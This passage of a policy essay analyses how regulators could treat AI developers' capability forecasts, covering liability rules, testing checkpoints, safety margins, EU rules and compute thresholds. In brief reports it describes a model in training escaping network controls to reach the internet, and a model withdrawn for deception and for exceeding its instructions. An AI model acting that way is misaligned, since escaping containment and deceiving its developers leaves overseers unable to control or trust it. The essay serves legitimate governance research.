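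Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing for harm caused by an ability that no competent forecaster could have foreseen, so the people harmed bear the loss. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe that legal responsibility for agents and machines depends on what people could foresee and what precautions they took. They warn that this basis may become increasingly unworkable as AI systems act in unexpected ways. They are writing about companies that use AI, but the difficulty is similar for developers.

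The narrowest rule penalises only knowing falsehoods, which almost entirely removes the role of luck. It works well against shading, because a developer that expects 8 hours and files 4 is lying, and the evidence would be in its planning documents. But the rule doesn't cover a developer that is sincerely careless, or one that avoids making an internal forecast so that nobody can contradict the filed one. A duty to keep records would partly address this. California's SB 53 goes further by protecting only statements that are both honest and reasonable. SB 1047's good-faith cure also required reporting the error in time.

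### Why a track record helps slowly

Luck tends to even out over many forecasts, so a regulator could wait for a pattern before penalising anyone. Suppose a developer gives five ranges and claims 90% confidence in each. If it is well calibrated and the outcomes are independent, the chance of two or more misses is

1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 8%

By the same calculation, an overconfident developer whose ranges are right only 70% of the time has a 47% chance of two or more misses in five forecasts. A rule that penalises two misses in five would therefore fail to catch that developer more than half the time. It could also penalise well-calibrated developers, since among ten of them there is a 57% chance that at least one has two or more misses.

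With 20 forecasts, the regulator could act after five misses. A calibrated developer has a 4% chance of missing that many, and the overconfident one has a 76% chance. If the regulator instead acted after nine misses in 50 forecasts, the chances would be 6% and 98%. But a developer that forecasts one frontier model a year would need 20 years to make even 20 forecasts.

Developers could produce forecasts faster by predicting many test scores for each model. But a model's scores aren't independent, so a regulator may learn little more from 20 forecasts for one model than from two or three. Forecasts for smaller models would add to the record, but success with them is weaker evidence about a frontier model.

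### Charges for wind-power forecasts

Electricity markets already charge people for honest forecasting errors. A grid operator has to keep supply equal to demand at all times, so generators schedule how much power they will deliver. If the wind drops and a wind farm delivers less than scheduled, someone else must supply the difference. The EU's 2019 Electricity Regulation makes market participants responsible for the imbalances they cause, with exemptions for some small renewable installations and demonstration projects.

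In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission set standard charges for shortfalls in Order No. 890 in 2007. For the largest shortfalls, a conventional generator pays 125% of the cost of the replacement power. Wind farms and other generators that depend on the weather pay no more than 110%, because they have less control over their output. If a wind farm falls 20 megawatt-hours short and replacement power costs $50 per megawatt-hour, at the 110% rate it pays $1,000 for the power plus a $100 surcharge.

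Charging a wind farm for its forecast errors is close to strict liability for a miss, and it is reasonable because each error has a small, measurable cost and luck averages out quickly. If the farm's average error each day has a standard deviation of 10% of its capacity and the days are independent, the average over a year has a standard deviation of only about 0.5%. A frontier developer might make only one comparable forecast in that year, which is too few for luck to average out. There is also no market price for a wrong forecast about cyberattacks, so a regulator couldn't copy the charge, although it could copy the lower rate for errors outside the developer's control.

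### Company forecasts in securities law

American securities law protects forecasters much more. Under the U.S. Code, a listed company isn't liable in a private lawsuit for a forward-looking statement, such as a revenue forecast, if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the results differ. Even without that label and those warnings, the company is liable only if the investors suing it prove that an executive who made or approved the statement actually knew it was false or misleading.

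The protection has limits that would matter for AI. It doesn't cover initial public offerings, or companies that courts or regulators have found in breach of the antifraud rules in the previous three years. It applies only to private lawsuits under the securities statutes, so it doesn't stop the government from bringing a case. The section itself doesn't require companies to update a forecast, which would be a serious gap for a model whose expected capabilities change during training.

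The two defences are alternatives, so the law, read literally, protects a company that knows its forecast is false if its warnings are good enough. *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (Horwich, 2010) is about whether this reading is correct. A law on AI forecasts should settle the point in its text, since a developer could easily attach a long list of warnings to a forecast it didn't believe.

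In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about opinions in the documents a company files before selling shares, the US Supreme Court was stricter about how an opinion was formed. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains that an opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it later proves wrong. The company can still be liable if it didn't sincerely hold the opinion. It can also be liable for leaving out important facts about what it had checked or knew, if those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would understand from the statement. Under a similar rule, a developer that wrote "we believe this model will remain below the threshold" without running any relevant tests could be liable.

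Even lenient rules encourage defensive writing. According to Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026), when regulators extended risk warnings to annual and quarterly reports in 2005, they expected two or three pages. The warnings have since become one of the longest parts of annual reports because lawyers list generic hazards for legal protection. AI developers would have the same reason to warn of every conceivable ability, and officials would have to guess which warnings the developers took seriously.

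### The L'Aquila earthquake case

People often cite the L'Aquila case as proof that courts will punish scientists for a failed prediction. On 6 April 2009, an earthquake killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila, Italy. Six days earlier, after months of smaller tremors, six scientists and engineers had met in the city with Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, to assess the risk. Prosecutors later charged all seven with manslaughter and causing injury through negligence.

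The prosecutors accused the seven of assessing the risk superficially and of giving officials and residents incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information, not of failing to predict the earthquake. They argued that this information caused deaths by reassuring some residents, who stayed indoors after the early tremors that night when they would usually have gone outside.

In October 2012, a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014, an appeals court acquitted the six scientists and engineers and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld that outcome a year later. Before the meeting, De Bernardinis had told a television interviewer that the tremors were a favourable sign because they released energy, a claim that seismologists reject.

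The final result fits a rule that punishes careless public reassurance and spares experts whose assessment was defensible at the time. But the scientists' acquittal took more than five years, and thousands of researchers had signed a letter protesting the prosecution as punishment for not predicting an earthquake. Rules about careless work can frighten honest forecasters too, especially when the penalty is prison. Under such a rule, an AI developer's staff would have good reason to put fewer of their doubts in writing.

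## Shorter intervals between checkpoints

A forecast for a whole training run covers a large increase in compute, and its error grows with the size of that increase. A regulator could ask for several short forecasts instead. The developer would forecast what the model will be able to do at the next checkpoint, test it there, and base the following forecast on the result, so an error would last only until the next test.

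### The condition for continuing

At each checkpoint, the developer has to decide whether the model can go on training without the extra safeguards that apply above a capability threshold. It can if

T − m > g + e

where T is the threshold, m is the measured score, g is the largest plausible gain before the developer has its next result, and e is the most by which the test may have understated the model. The left side is the safety margin.

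Suppose the threshold is a score of 60% on a test of hacking skills. Ten times the compute usually adds 15 points, but the developer can't rule out a gain of 25, and the test may understate the model's ability by 5.

| Increase in compute before the next result | Largest plausible gain | Margin needed | Training can continue below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 25 points | 30 points | 30% |
| 4 times | 15 points | 20 points | 40% |
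| 2 times | 7.5 points | 12.5 points | 47.5% |

More frequent tests appeal to developers mainly because they let a harmless model train for longer before anyone has to treat it as dangerous.

The same condition gives the longest safe interval, as a multiple of compute:

10^((T − m − e)/s)

where s is the largest plausible gain from ten times the compute, here 25 points. At a score of 40% the interval is 4x, at 47.5% it is 2x, and at 52% it is only about 1.3x. Above 55% no interval is short enough, because measurement error alone could hide a crossing. A fixed interval therefore wastes tests on weak models and leaves too long a gap for models near the threshold.

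### The intervals of 2023 and 2024

Three developers published fixed intervals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed the company to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It set a sixfold safety buffer so that training could continue during the tests. Anthropic described the policy as partly still being developed while in use.

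OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December 2023 with an interval of 2x. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* explains that testers would first fine-tune the model for dangerous capabilities, then test it with and without its safeguards.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was less firm, saying in May 2024 that it was aiming to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. According to a forum post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, the tests were to have a buffer of at least 6x so that no model would reach a critical level of capability between them. A buffer of exactly 6x would have left no margin for measurement error.

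The companies that made these voluntary commitments expected to change them. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared such commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and then improves. He suggested that critics focus less on the commitments' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them and whether they settle the open questions.

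### A run that grows tenfold

Suppose a developer's last tested model used 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute and its next run will reach 10²⁶. A 4x rule requires one test during the run, at 4 × 10²⁵, because the next would come at 1.6 × 10²⁶, after the run has ended. Google DeepMind's 6x interval would also have required one test. A 2x rule requires three, at 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁵.

If the run lasts 100 days and uses compute at a steady rate, the 4x test falls on day 40 and the model then trains for another 60 days. The 2x tests fall on days 20, 40 and 80. The developer would presumably test the finished model under any rule, but that test would come too late to prevent harm during training.

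### What replaced the fixed intervals

The October revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the 4x figure but lengthened the interval from three months to six. Anthropic had found that testing every three months led its teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. It rewrote the policy completely in February 2026. The version in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on a safety roadmap and Risk Reports, with rules for their timing and for outside review.

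OpenAI dropped its 2x rule in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* has since required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development for those with "Critical" capability. AiNews reported that OpenAI was expanding its automated tests because updates were becoming more frequent and depended less on major training runs. This change is a good reason to stop counting only compute. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI also reconsiders the EU reports for its most capable models at least every six months, and must revise them if post-training changes a model's capabilities.

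Google DeepMind has added warning levels, called "Tracked Capability Levels", to its Frontier Safety Framework. These prompt an assessment once a risk is significant but before it becomes critical, as frontierrisk explains in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

The newer rules fit the way companies now build models, but they are harder to enforce. An outsider with access to the compute records could have checked whether OpenAI tested at every doubling. It is much harder to prove that a company should have noticed a risk becoming significant.

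### Trigger points in the EU Code

The EU has left the interval to the developer. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, signatories choose "trigger points" for extra evaluations throughout a model's life, then describe and justify them in their frameworks. A signatory can define them by:

- time, such as once a month;
- training compute, such as every doubling;
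- development stage, such as the end of pretraining;
- user access, such as the day before staff start using the model;
- inference compute, meaning how much computation the model may use to answer;
- affordances, meaning what the model can reach or act on, such as the internet or a company's code.

The examples are illustrations, since the Code gives no numbers. The last three triggers cover gains that a rule based on training compute misses.

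The evaluations at these points can be "lighter-touch", for instance automated, and don't have to meet the Code's full standards for model evaluations. Signatories also consider serious incidents and monitoring after release. If any of this suggests a problem, they have to assess the model more broadly or deeply, or carry out the full process of identifying, analysing and judging its risks. They must go through the full process at least once before putting the model on the market.

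Cheap tests can be run more often, but they are usually less accurate. In the hacking example, an automated test that might understate the model's ability by 12 points would need a margin of 19.5 points if run at every doubling. A thorough test run at every 4x increase would need 20, so the weaker test would cancel nearly all the benefit of the shorter interval. A regulator reviewing a signatory's trigger points should therefore ask how large each test's error is, as well as how often the signatory runs it.

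### Jumps between tests

The condition for continuing is only as reliable as the estimate of g. When an ability appears abruptly, the scores at earlier checkpoints may give no indication of how much the model could gain in the next interval. Halving the interval lets the developer discover the jump sooner, after less further training, but doesn't prevent it.

One response is to test for the smaller skills a model would need before it could do something dangerous. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes tracking these skills, which for a cyberattack might include finding a weakness in a program and moving from one computer to another. Apollo Research, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants developers to report such skills to government AI institutes as soon as they find them, and the institutes to warn one another.

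This should give earlier warning for abilities that people understand well. Someone still has to list the right parts, and a model may reach the ability by a route nobody thought of. A model can also have every part but fail to combine them until late in training, so the final jump may still happen between two checkpoints.

### Partly trained models

A half-trained model usually does worse than a finished one that used the same compute. Developers tend to lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, which reduces the loss further, and a model without post-training may not follow instructions at all. A low score on day 40 of training may therefore mean only that the model is unfinished.

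OpenAI's 2023 rule dealt with part of this by having testers fine-tune the model first. A developer can also copy the partly trained model, train the copy briefly at a lower learning rate, give it a little post-training and test it while the main run continues. This uses extra compute, and the test still misses whatever the full post-training will add.

Those later gains can exceed the gain from a whole interval. Suppose reinforcement learning adds 20% to the FLOP used but improves the model as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute would. A rule based on FLOP would require no test, even though the model has improved more than it would over a normal 4x interval. Effective compute should include such gains, but the developer can't know their size until it has tested the model. The early policies therefore combined a compute interval with a calendar one, and any legal rule would,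 for the same reason, need a checkpoint before and after each major stage of post-training.

### Slow tests

Training can continue during a test, so the version being tested is out of date by the time the results arrive. Suppose each test in the 100-day run takes 14 days. Under the 4x rule, the developer starts a test on day 40 and gets the result on day 54. By then, the model has used 5.4 times the compute of the last version the developer already had results for. This is within Anthropic's old sixfold buffer, and it shows why the buffer had to be larger than the interval between tests.

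Under the 2x rule, the first result arrives on day 34, at 3.4 times the compute of the last tested model. The delay raises the margin needed in the hacking example from 12.5 points to about 18 under the 2x rule, and from 20 to about 23 under the 4x rule. Slow tests therefore reduce the advantage of more frequent testing from 7.5 points to about 5. The delay matters most early in the run, because two weeks of training then adds proportionally more compute.

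The developer could pause the run during each test, which would add 14 idle days under the 4x rule and 42 under the 2x rule. Tests for some dangers would probably take longer than two weeks. The trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks gave them eight weeks, more than half the length of this run. Nobody could repeat that trial at every doubling, so checkpoints for biological weapons have to rely on quicker and less direct tests.

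### Pressure to finish the run

Stopping a run becomes harder as it nears the end. If a 100-day run costs $1 billion, a company will start it only if it expects the model to be worth more than that. By day 80 it has spent $800 million that it can't recover, so finishing makes financial sense if the model will be worth more than the $200 million left to spend. Even if that day's test results are bad enough to halve the model's expected value, finishing would still be profitable, so the company has a strong reason to explain the results away.

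David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, described a culture of "perpetual sprints" when he resigned, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He objected to relying on trial and error, and thought AI companies should operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports.

OpenAI stopped training several times in 2026. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It also held back its largest planned run while it trained and tested smaller models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training got past the company's network controls and gained limited internet access, and that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its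 most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI resumed on 1 October, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop. They are weaker evidence that a checkpoint would make it stop, because the September pause followed an escape, and the August pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence of dangerous cyber skills. A disappointing result on a scheduled test, without an incident, would probably create much less pressure to stop.

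Stopping also doesn't always lose the whole investment. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of deception and a tendency to exceed its instructions, it still hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Stopping at a checkpoint at the end of pretraining therefore loses less money than it appears to, provided the base model itself is safe to keep.

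### Safety cases before reinforcement learning

A checkpoint can require a safety case as well as a test score. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines under which a developer would write a safety case before a frontier reinforcement learning run. Several senior managers would review it, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious safety alert in time.

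OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use by staff or customers. By November the company had gone further, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

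A safety case reduces the need for an accurate capability forecast because it can rely on containment. If a model has no internet access and monitors watch everything it does, the developer can be wrong about its hacking score without putting anyone outside at risk. But containment still depends on the model's capabilities, and a sandbox that holds a model on day 20 of a training run may not hold it on day 80. OpenAI has its strongest models attack the sandbox to find gaps, but those models may be weaker than the one the run will produce. A safety case should therefore state the highest capability level it covers, and the developer should have to renew it before the model passes that level.

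Thezvi would welcome the guidelines in full but doubts they would make a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would also give the board and technical staff vetoes, so that one layer of management doesn't control every decision. Outsiders have begun to see some of the evidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, who can get access to partly trained models. Thezvi points out that this is less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

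Perplexity, the measure OpenAI prefers for its proposed industry-wide limits, is a poor trigger for this stage of training. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much better at hacking through reinforcement learning without coming any closer to the next perplexity limit.

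### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Once a model can speed up AI research, a missed capability in one model can affect how quickly the developer builds the next. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable. Its CEO, Amodei, recommended an industry-wide wait of 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

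The wait slows research only a little, because the company can keep using its older models. Suppose the previous model makes research 1.6 times as fast as people working alone, and the new one makes it twice as fast. Over a 14-day wait, the company loses the equivalent of 5.6 days of unaided work, which it could make up in under three days with the new model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would take 12 to 18 days to make up.

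The more useful effect for forecasting is the time the developer gets to test a finished model before that model changes the next forecast. Fourteen days is enough for automated tests and some expert work, but a trial as long as the eight-week laboratory study would fit only into the longer wait.

Compliance with the rule is also hard to check from outside. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and that Anthropic decides what qualifies. Work to improve a model's monitoring often uses the same code as work to improve its training. An outside evaluator would need access to internal logs to tell whether a new model had spent its first two weeks on safety research.

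### Penalising a skipped checkpoint

Shorter intervals make each forecast more accurate but give the developer more chances to be wrong. In the earlier example of fines for underestimates, an honest developer had a 31% chance of being fined when random error had a standard deviation of two doublings. Suppose four forecasts replace the single one, and their errors are independent and have the same standard deviation. That standard deviation is then one doubling, and each forecast has a 16% chance of an underestimate large enough to be fined, but the chance of at least one in the four is 50%. A law that fined every such underestimate would punish honest developers more often than it would with a single forecast, even though the public would be safer.

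It makes more sense to fine developers for skipping a checkpoint. A developer fully controls whether it tests on time, and logs can prove whether it did. If it tests on time, it pays no fine, however inaccurate its forecasts are. If a test costs $5 million and a regulator catches four out of five skipped tests, a fine above $6.25 million would make skipping unprofitable. If the law also required a two-week pause that cost the developer $10 million a day, skipping would save $145 million, and the fine would have to exceed about $181 million.

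A wrong forecast would still have consequences. The developer should have to use a larger g in the next interval, and so test sooner or add safeguards earlier. This would take time and money but wouldn't imply wrongdoing. Continuing past a threshold without the required safeguards is different because the developer already has the test result and chooses to proceed.

The law would have to define what triggers a checkpoint. Effective compute is a poor basis for a fine, since two experts can disagree about how much better an algorithm is. Raw FLOP is easy to count but leaves out gains from better algorithms, which can be large. If better algorithms make each operation three times as useful and the developer uses 3.4 times as many operations, effective compute grows about tenfold, yet a rule that requires a test at each fourfold increase in raw FLOP would require none during the run. A workable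 rule would probably combine raw compute with fixed dates and events, such as the start of reinforcement learning or the first use by the developer's staff.

A developer could also meet every deadline with tests too weak to find anything. The regulator would need to approve the tests in advance or have outsiders repeat some of them. It would also need to treat a test the developer knew was inadequate as if it had been skipped. Disputes about the quality of a test would bring back some of the uncertainty of a negligence rule, but they would be about tests the developer had already run on an existing model.

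## Conservative defaults and safety margins

Checkpoints help only once a developer has a model to test. Before that, or when test results are ambiguous, a regulator can set a conservative default that requires the developer to treat the model as having a dangerous capability if a forecast can't rule it out. The developer then keeps extra safeguards in place until it has good evidence that the model doesn't need them. Since almost no forecast can rule out a capability completely, the law has to specify how much doubt triggers the default.

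### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs C, and L is the expected loss it would avert if the model has crossed the threshold. If the probability of crossing is p, the precaution saves p · L on average, so it is worthwhile when

p · L > C, or p > C/L

L is usually much smaller than the damage from the worst possible disaster. If a model that crosses the threshold creates a 1% chance of an attack causing $100 billion of damage, and safeguards would stop half of such attacks, L is $500 million. Safeguards that cost $5 million are then worthwhile if the chance of crossing the threshold is above 1%. A six-month delay that costs $300 million and averts the same loss is worthwhile only if the chance is above 60%. The law should therefore require cheap precautions at a low probability and expensive ones only at a high probability. Requiring developers to treat a model as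 dangerous, without specifying the precautions, would be too vague.

Lawmakers can't leave this choice to a company that couldn't pay for all the harm. A company that expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage would wait until the chance of crossing reached 10% before spending the $5 million. Officials would still have to estimate L, which is probably the hardest number to get right. If they overestimate it by a factor of five, they will require safeguards when the probability is only a fifth of what it should be to justify them.

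### How far below the threshold a forecast must be

Let T be the threshold and M the median forecast, both measured in doublings of a model's time horizon. If forecasting errors follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with standard deviation σ, the chance of crossing is

P = 1 − Φ((T − M)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. To keep P under 1%, the median forecast has to be at least 2.33 standard deviations below the threshold. The table applies this to a threshold of 32 hours.

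| σ, in doublings | Margin needed, in doublings | Highest median forecast allowed | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 14 hours | 5 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 6.4 hours | 9 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 1.3 hours | 19 |

The last column assumes that time horizons double every four months, which is slightly slower than METR's results for the two Claude models in 2025 imply. If safeguards cost $2 million a month, a developer with a σ of 2 would pay about $37 million for them before the date it expects to cross the threshold, while a developer with a σ of 0.5 would pay about $9 million. The $28 million difference is due to the extra uncertainty, and the less certain developer may have been just as careful.

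A 19-month margin would probably cover every new model from the leading companies. The default would then, in practice, apply to all frontier models, and nobody would need a forecast to enforce it.

### Fatter tails

If forecast errors follow a bell curve, very large errors are extremely rare. Abilities that appear abruptly and new post-training methods could make them more common, giving the distribution fatter tails. The table compares the bell curve with a fat-tailed distribution that has the same standard deviation (Student's t with three degrees of freedom).

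| Accepted chance of crossing | Margin with a bell curve | Margin with fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3σ | 0.9σ |
| 1% | 2.3σ | 2.6σ |
| 0.1% | 3.1σ | 5.9σ |
| 0.01% | 3.7σ | 12.8σ |

The shape of the tail makes little difference to the margin at an accepted chance of 1%, as long as σ is right, but it nearly doubles the margin at 0.1%. If the possible loss is enormous and the safeguards are cheap, the accepted chance may be lower still, and the margin then depends almost entirely on a guess about very rare errors. It would be more sensible to require cheap safeguards for every frontier model, whatever its developer forecasts.

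A small chance of a surprise matters more when developers calculate σ from ordinary forecasts. Suppose σ is 0.5 in 19 out of 20 forecasts, but 3 in the remaining one because a new technique or ability upsets the trend. A developer that had seen only ordinary errors would keep a margin of 1.2 doublings and expect a 1% chance of crossing. The true chance would be 2.7%, and reducing it to 1% would take a margin of 2.5 doublings, or about 10 months of progress.

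Nobody can yet check how often these rare errors occur. An error that occurs once in 100 forecasts has a 95% chance of appearing at least once only after about 300 forecasts, and the public record for named frontier models contains far fewer.

### The AI Act's rebuttable presumption

The AI Act sets a conservative default for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Unless the provider shows otherwise, the law treats such a model as matching or exceeding the most advanced ones, and the provider must meet the extra duties for systemic risk. This presumption is still in the European Commission's *Article 51* text of 27 July 2026.

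Under the European Commission's *Article 52* text, the provider can contest this by sending "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification to show that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject insufficient arguments, so unresolved doubt counts against the provider.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what evidence can rebut the presumption. The provider should describe the capabilities it has measured or expects, including benchmark scores forecast from scaling analyses. The Commission also advises providers to describe details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected tool use. It considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. Planned safeguards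 don't count, because a model that needs them still poses a systemic risk.

A capability forecast can therefore already affect a company's legal duties in the EU, and the required forecast is fairly easy to make. Suppose the most advanced models average 85% on a broad set of benchmarks, and a provider forecasts 65% for its own model, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The forecast is four standard deviations below the frontier. Scaling laws are most accurate for averages like this, and the provider doesn't have to predict whether the model could help with a particular attack. "Most advanced" is also relative, so the frontier will probably be further ahead by the time the model is finished.

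The provider still has to comply while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the information proves incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. A provider that makes an honest forecast and reports that it was wrong should therefore lose its exemption without paying a fine.

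These duties can also apply to a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, because the Commission can designate it on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider must then wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

### The safety margin in the EU Code

The Code of Practice uses a margin instead of a presumption. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory's safety margin has to allow for:

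- changes in the source of the risk, such as capability improvements after the assessment;
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as under-elicitation (testers failing to bring out all the model can do) or the historical accuracy of similar assessments;
- safeguards that people might bypass or switch off.

The Code gives no figure for the margin, and neither did the early versions of SB 1047. A signatory could calculate one for capability by separating the gains it expects from the errors it can't predict:

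margin = expected later gains + expected under-elicitation + 2.33 · √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²)

The three standard deviations are for errors in estimating later gains and under-elicitation, and for the remaining error seen in past assessments. If the developer expects later gains of 1 doubling and under-elicitation of 0.5 doublings, and the standard deviations are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 doublings, the margin is about 3.8 doublings, or 15 months of progress.

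The square root is correct only if the errors are independent. If one new technique could increase all three errors at once, the developer should add the standard deviations directly, which raises the margin to about 5.5 doublings, or 22 months. Possible safeguard failures need a separate estimate because they don't change what the model can do.

The reference to historical accuracy gives developers a reason to keep a record of their forecasts. A developer that estimates σ from only five past errors needs a margin of about 3.4 times that estimate to keep the chance of crossing the threshold at 1%, compared with 2.33 times if σ were known, because the estimate itself is uncertain. With 20 past errors, it needs about 2.5 times. Both figures assume that forecasts are unbiased and their errors follow a bell curve.

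Signatories to the Code may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before proceeding. Their report to the AI Office must describe the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for accepting the risks would fail. A regulator can then challenge a margin that looks too small, although the Code doesn't say how small is too small.

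### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy already contained a conservative default, and the company applied it when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tests that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. The report also notes that deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards takes longer as models approach a threshold. Anthropic had ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

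Anthropic released another new model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards because it had improved only modestly on the weapons tests. Testing therefore allowed the company to treat two models of the same generation differently, which a compute threshold could not have done if both exceeded it.

ASL-3 required protection against both misuse and theft. To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate language models that check users' messages and the model's answers and block a narrow range of harmful information. It also set up monitoring, paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and planned to fix serious gaps within days or weeks. It could exempt customers with a legitimate need after vetting them. To prevent theft, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls. One required two people to authorise access to the model's weights, and another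 limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that copying the weights would take a thief longer.

Anthropic gave no figure for the cost, but reported that the classifiers added "moderate compute overhead" and would sometimes block legitimate requests. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, which limited the number of wrongly blocked requests. The company also wanted practice with safeguards it expected to need soon. If it was right about that, even a false alarm would mainly have made it spend the money earlier.

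Suppose, for illustration, that starting the safeguards early cost $20 million and would have averted an expected loss of $500 million if the model had crossed the threshold. Starting early was worthwhile if the chance of crossing was above 4%. Anthropic had warned of a "substantial probability" three months earlier, which presumably meant more than 4%.

But this was an easy case for a default. Anthropic had a finished model to test and could still sell it with the safeguards in place. If the default had prohibited release, Anthropic would have lost months of revenue, and a small chance that the model had crossed the threshold might not have justified that loss. The company had also written the rule and judged its own evidence. A regulator applying a similar rule before training would know less about the model and would probably face a developer arguing against the safeguards.

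### Compute as a proxy for risk

The machine learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for compute thresholds to work well. Later evidence partly supports her. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, reports that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened as developers rely more on reasoning at the time of use, synthetic data and frequent updates.

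A model's capability is also an imperfect guide to its risk. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, points out that a model that scores below frontier models on general tests may still be able to help with a cyberattack.

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these limits and want to use compute only to select models for closer review. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute to decide which models require notification and testing, then choosing safeguards based on the test results. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likewise describe a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best proxy available before deployment, because regulators can estimate it early and outsiders can verify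 it.

The cost-loss rule supports this narrower use. Suppose a round of basic tests costs $500,000 and would lead to safeguards that avert the $500 million loss if the model is dangerous. The tests are worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 0.1%, and a FLOP count may be enough to establish that. If the safeguards cost $50 million, the chance must be above 10%, and a regulator should want evidence about the model itself to establish that.

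A compute filter misses dangerous models that used too little compute to trigger it. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, which could also expose false reports. Vanschoren would combine capability tests with safety tests, and reserve the expensive tests for highly capable models or those intended for high-risk uses. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose comparing a model's weighted benchmark score with that of a reference model. They would update the method every six months and add measures to stop companies from deliberately scoring low. These proposals improve on a compute filter once a model exists. Before training, a regulator would have to use forecast scores, which would introduce forecasting errors.

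### Harmless models and small companies

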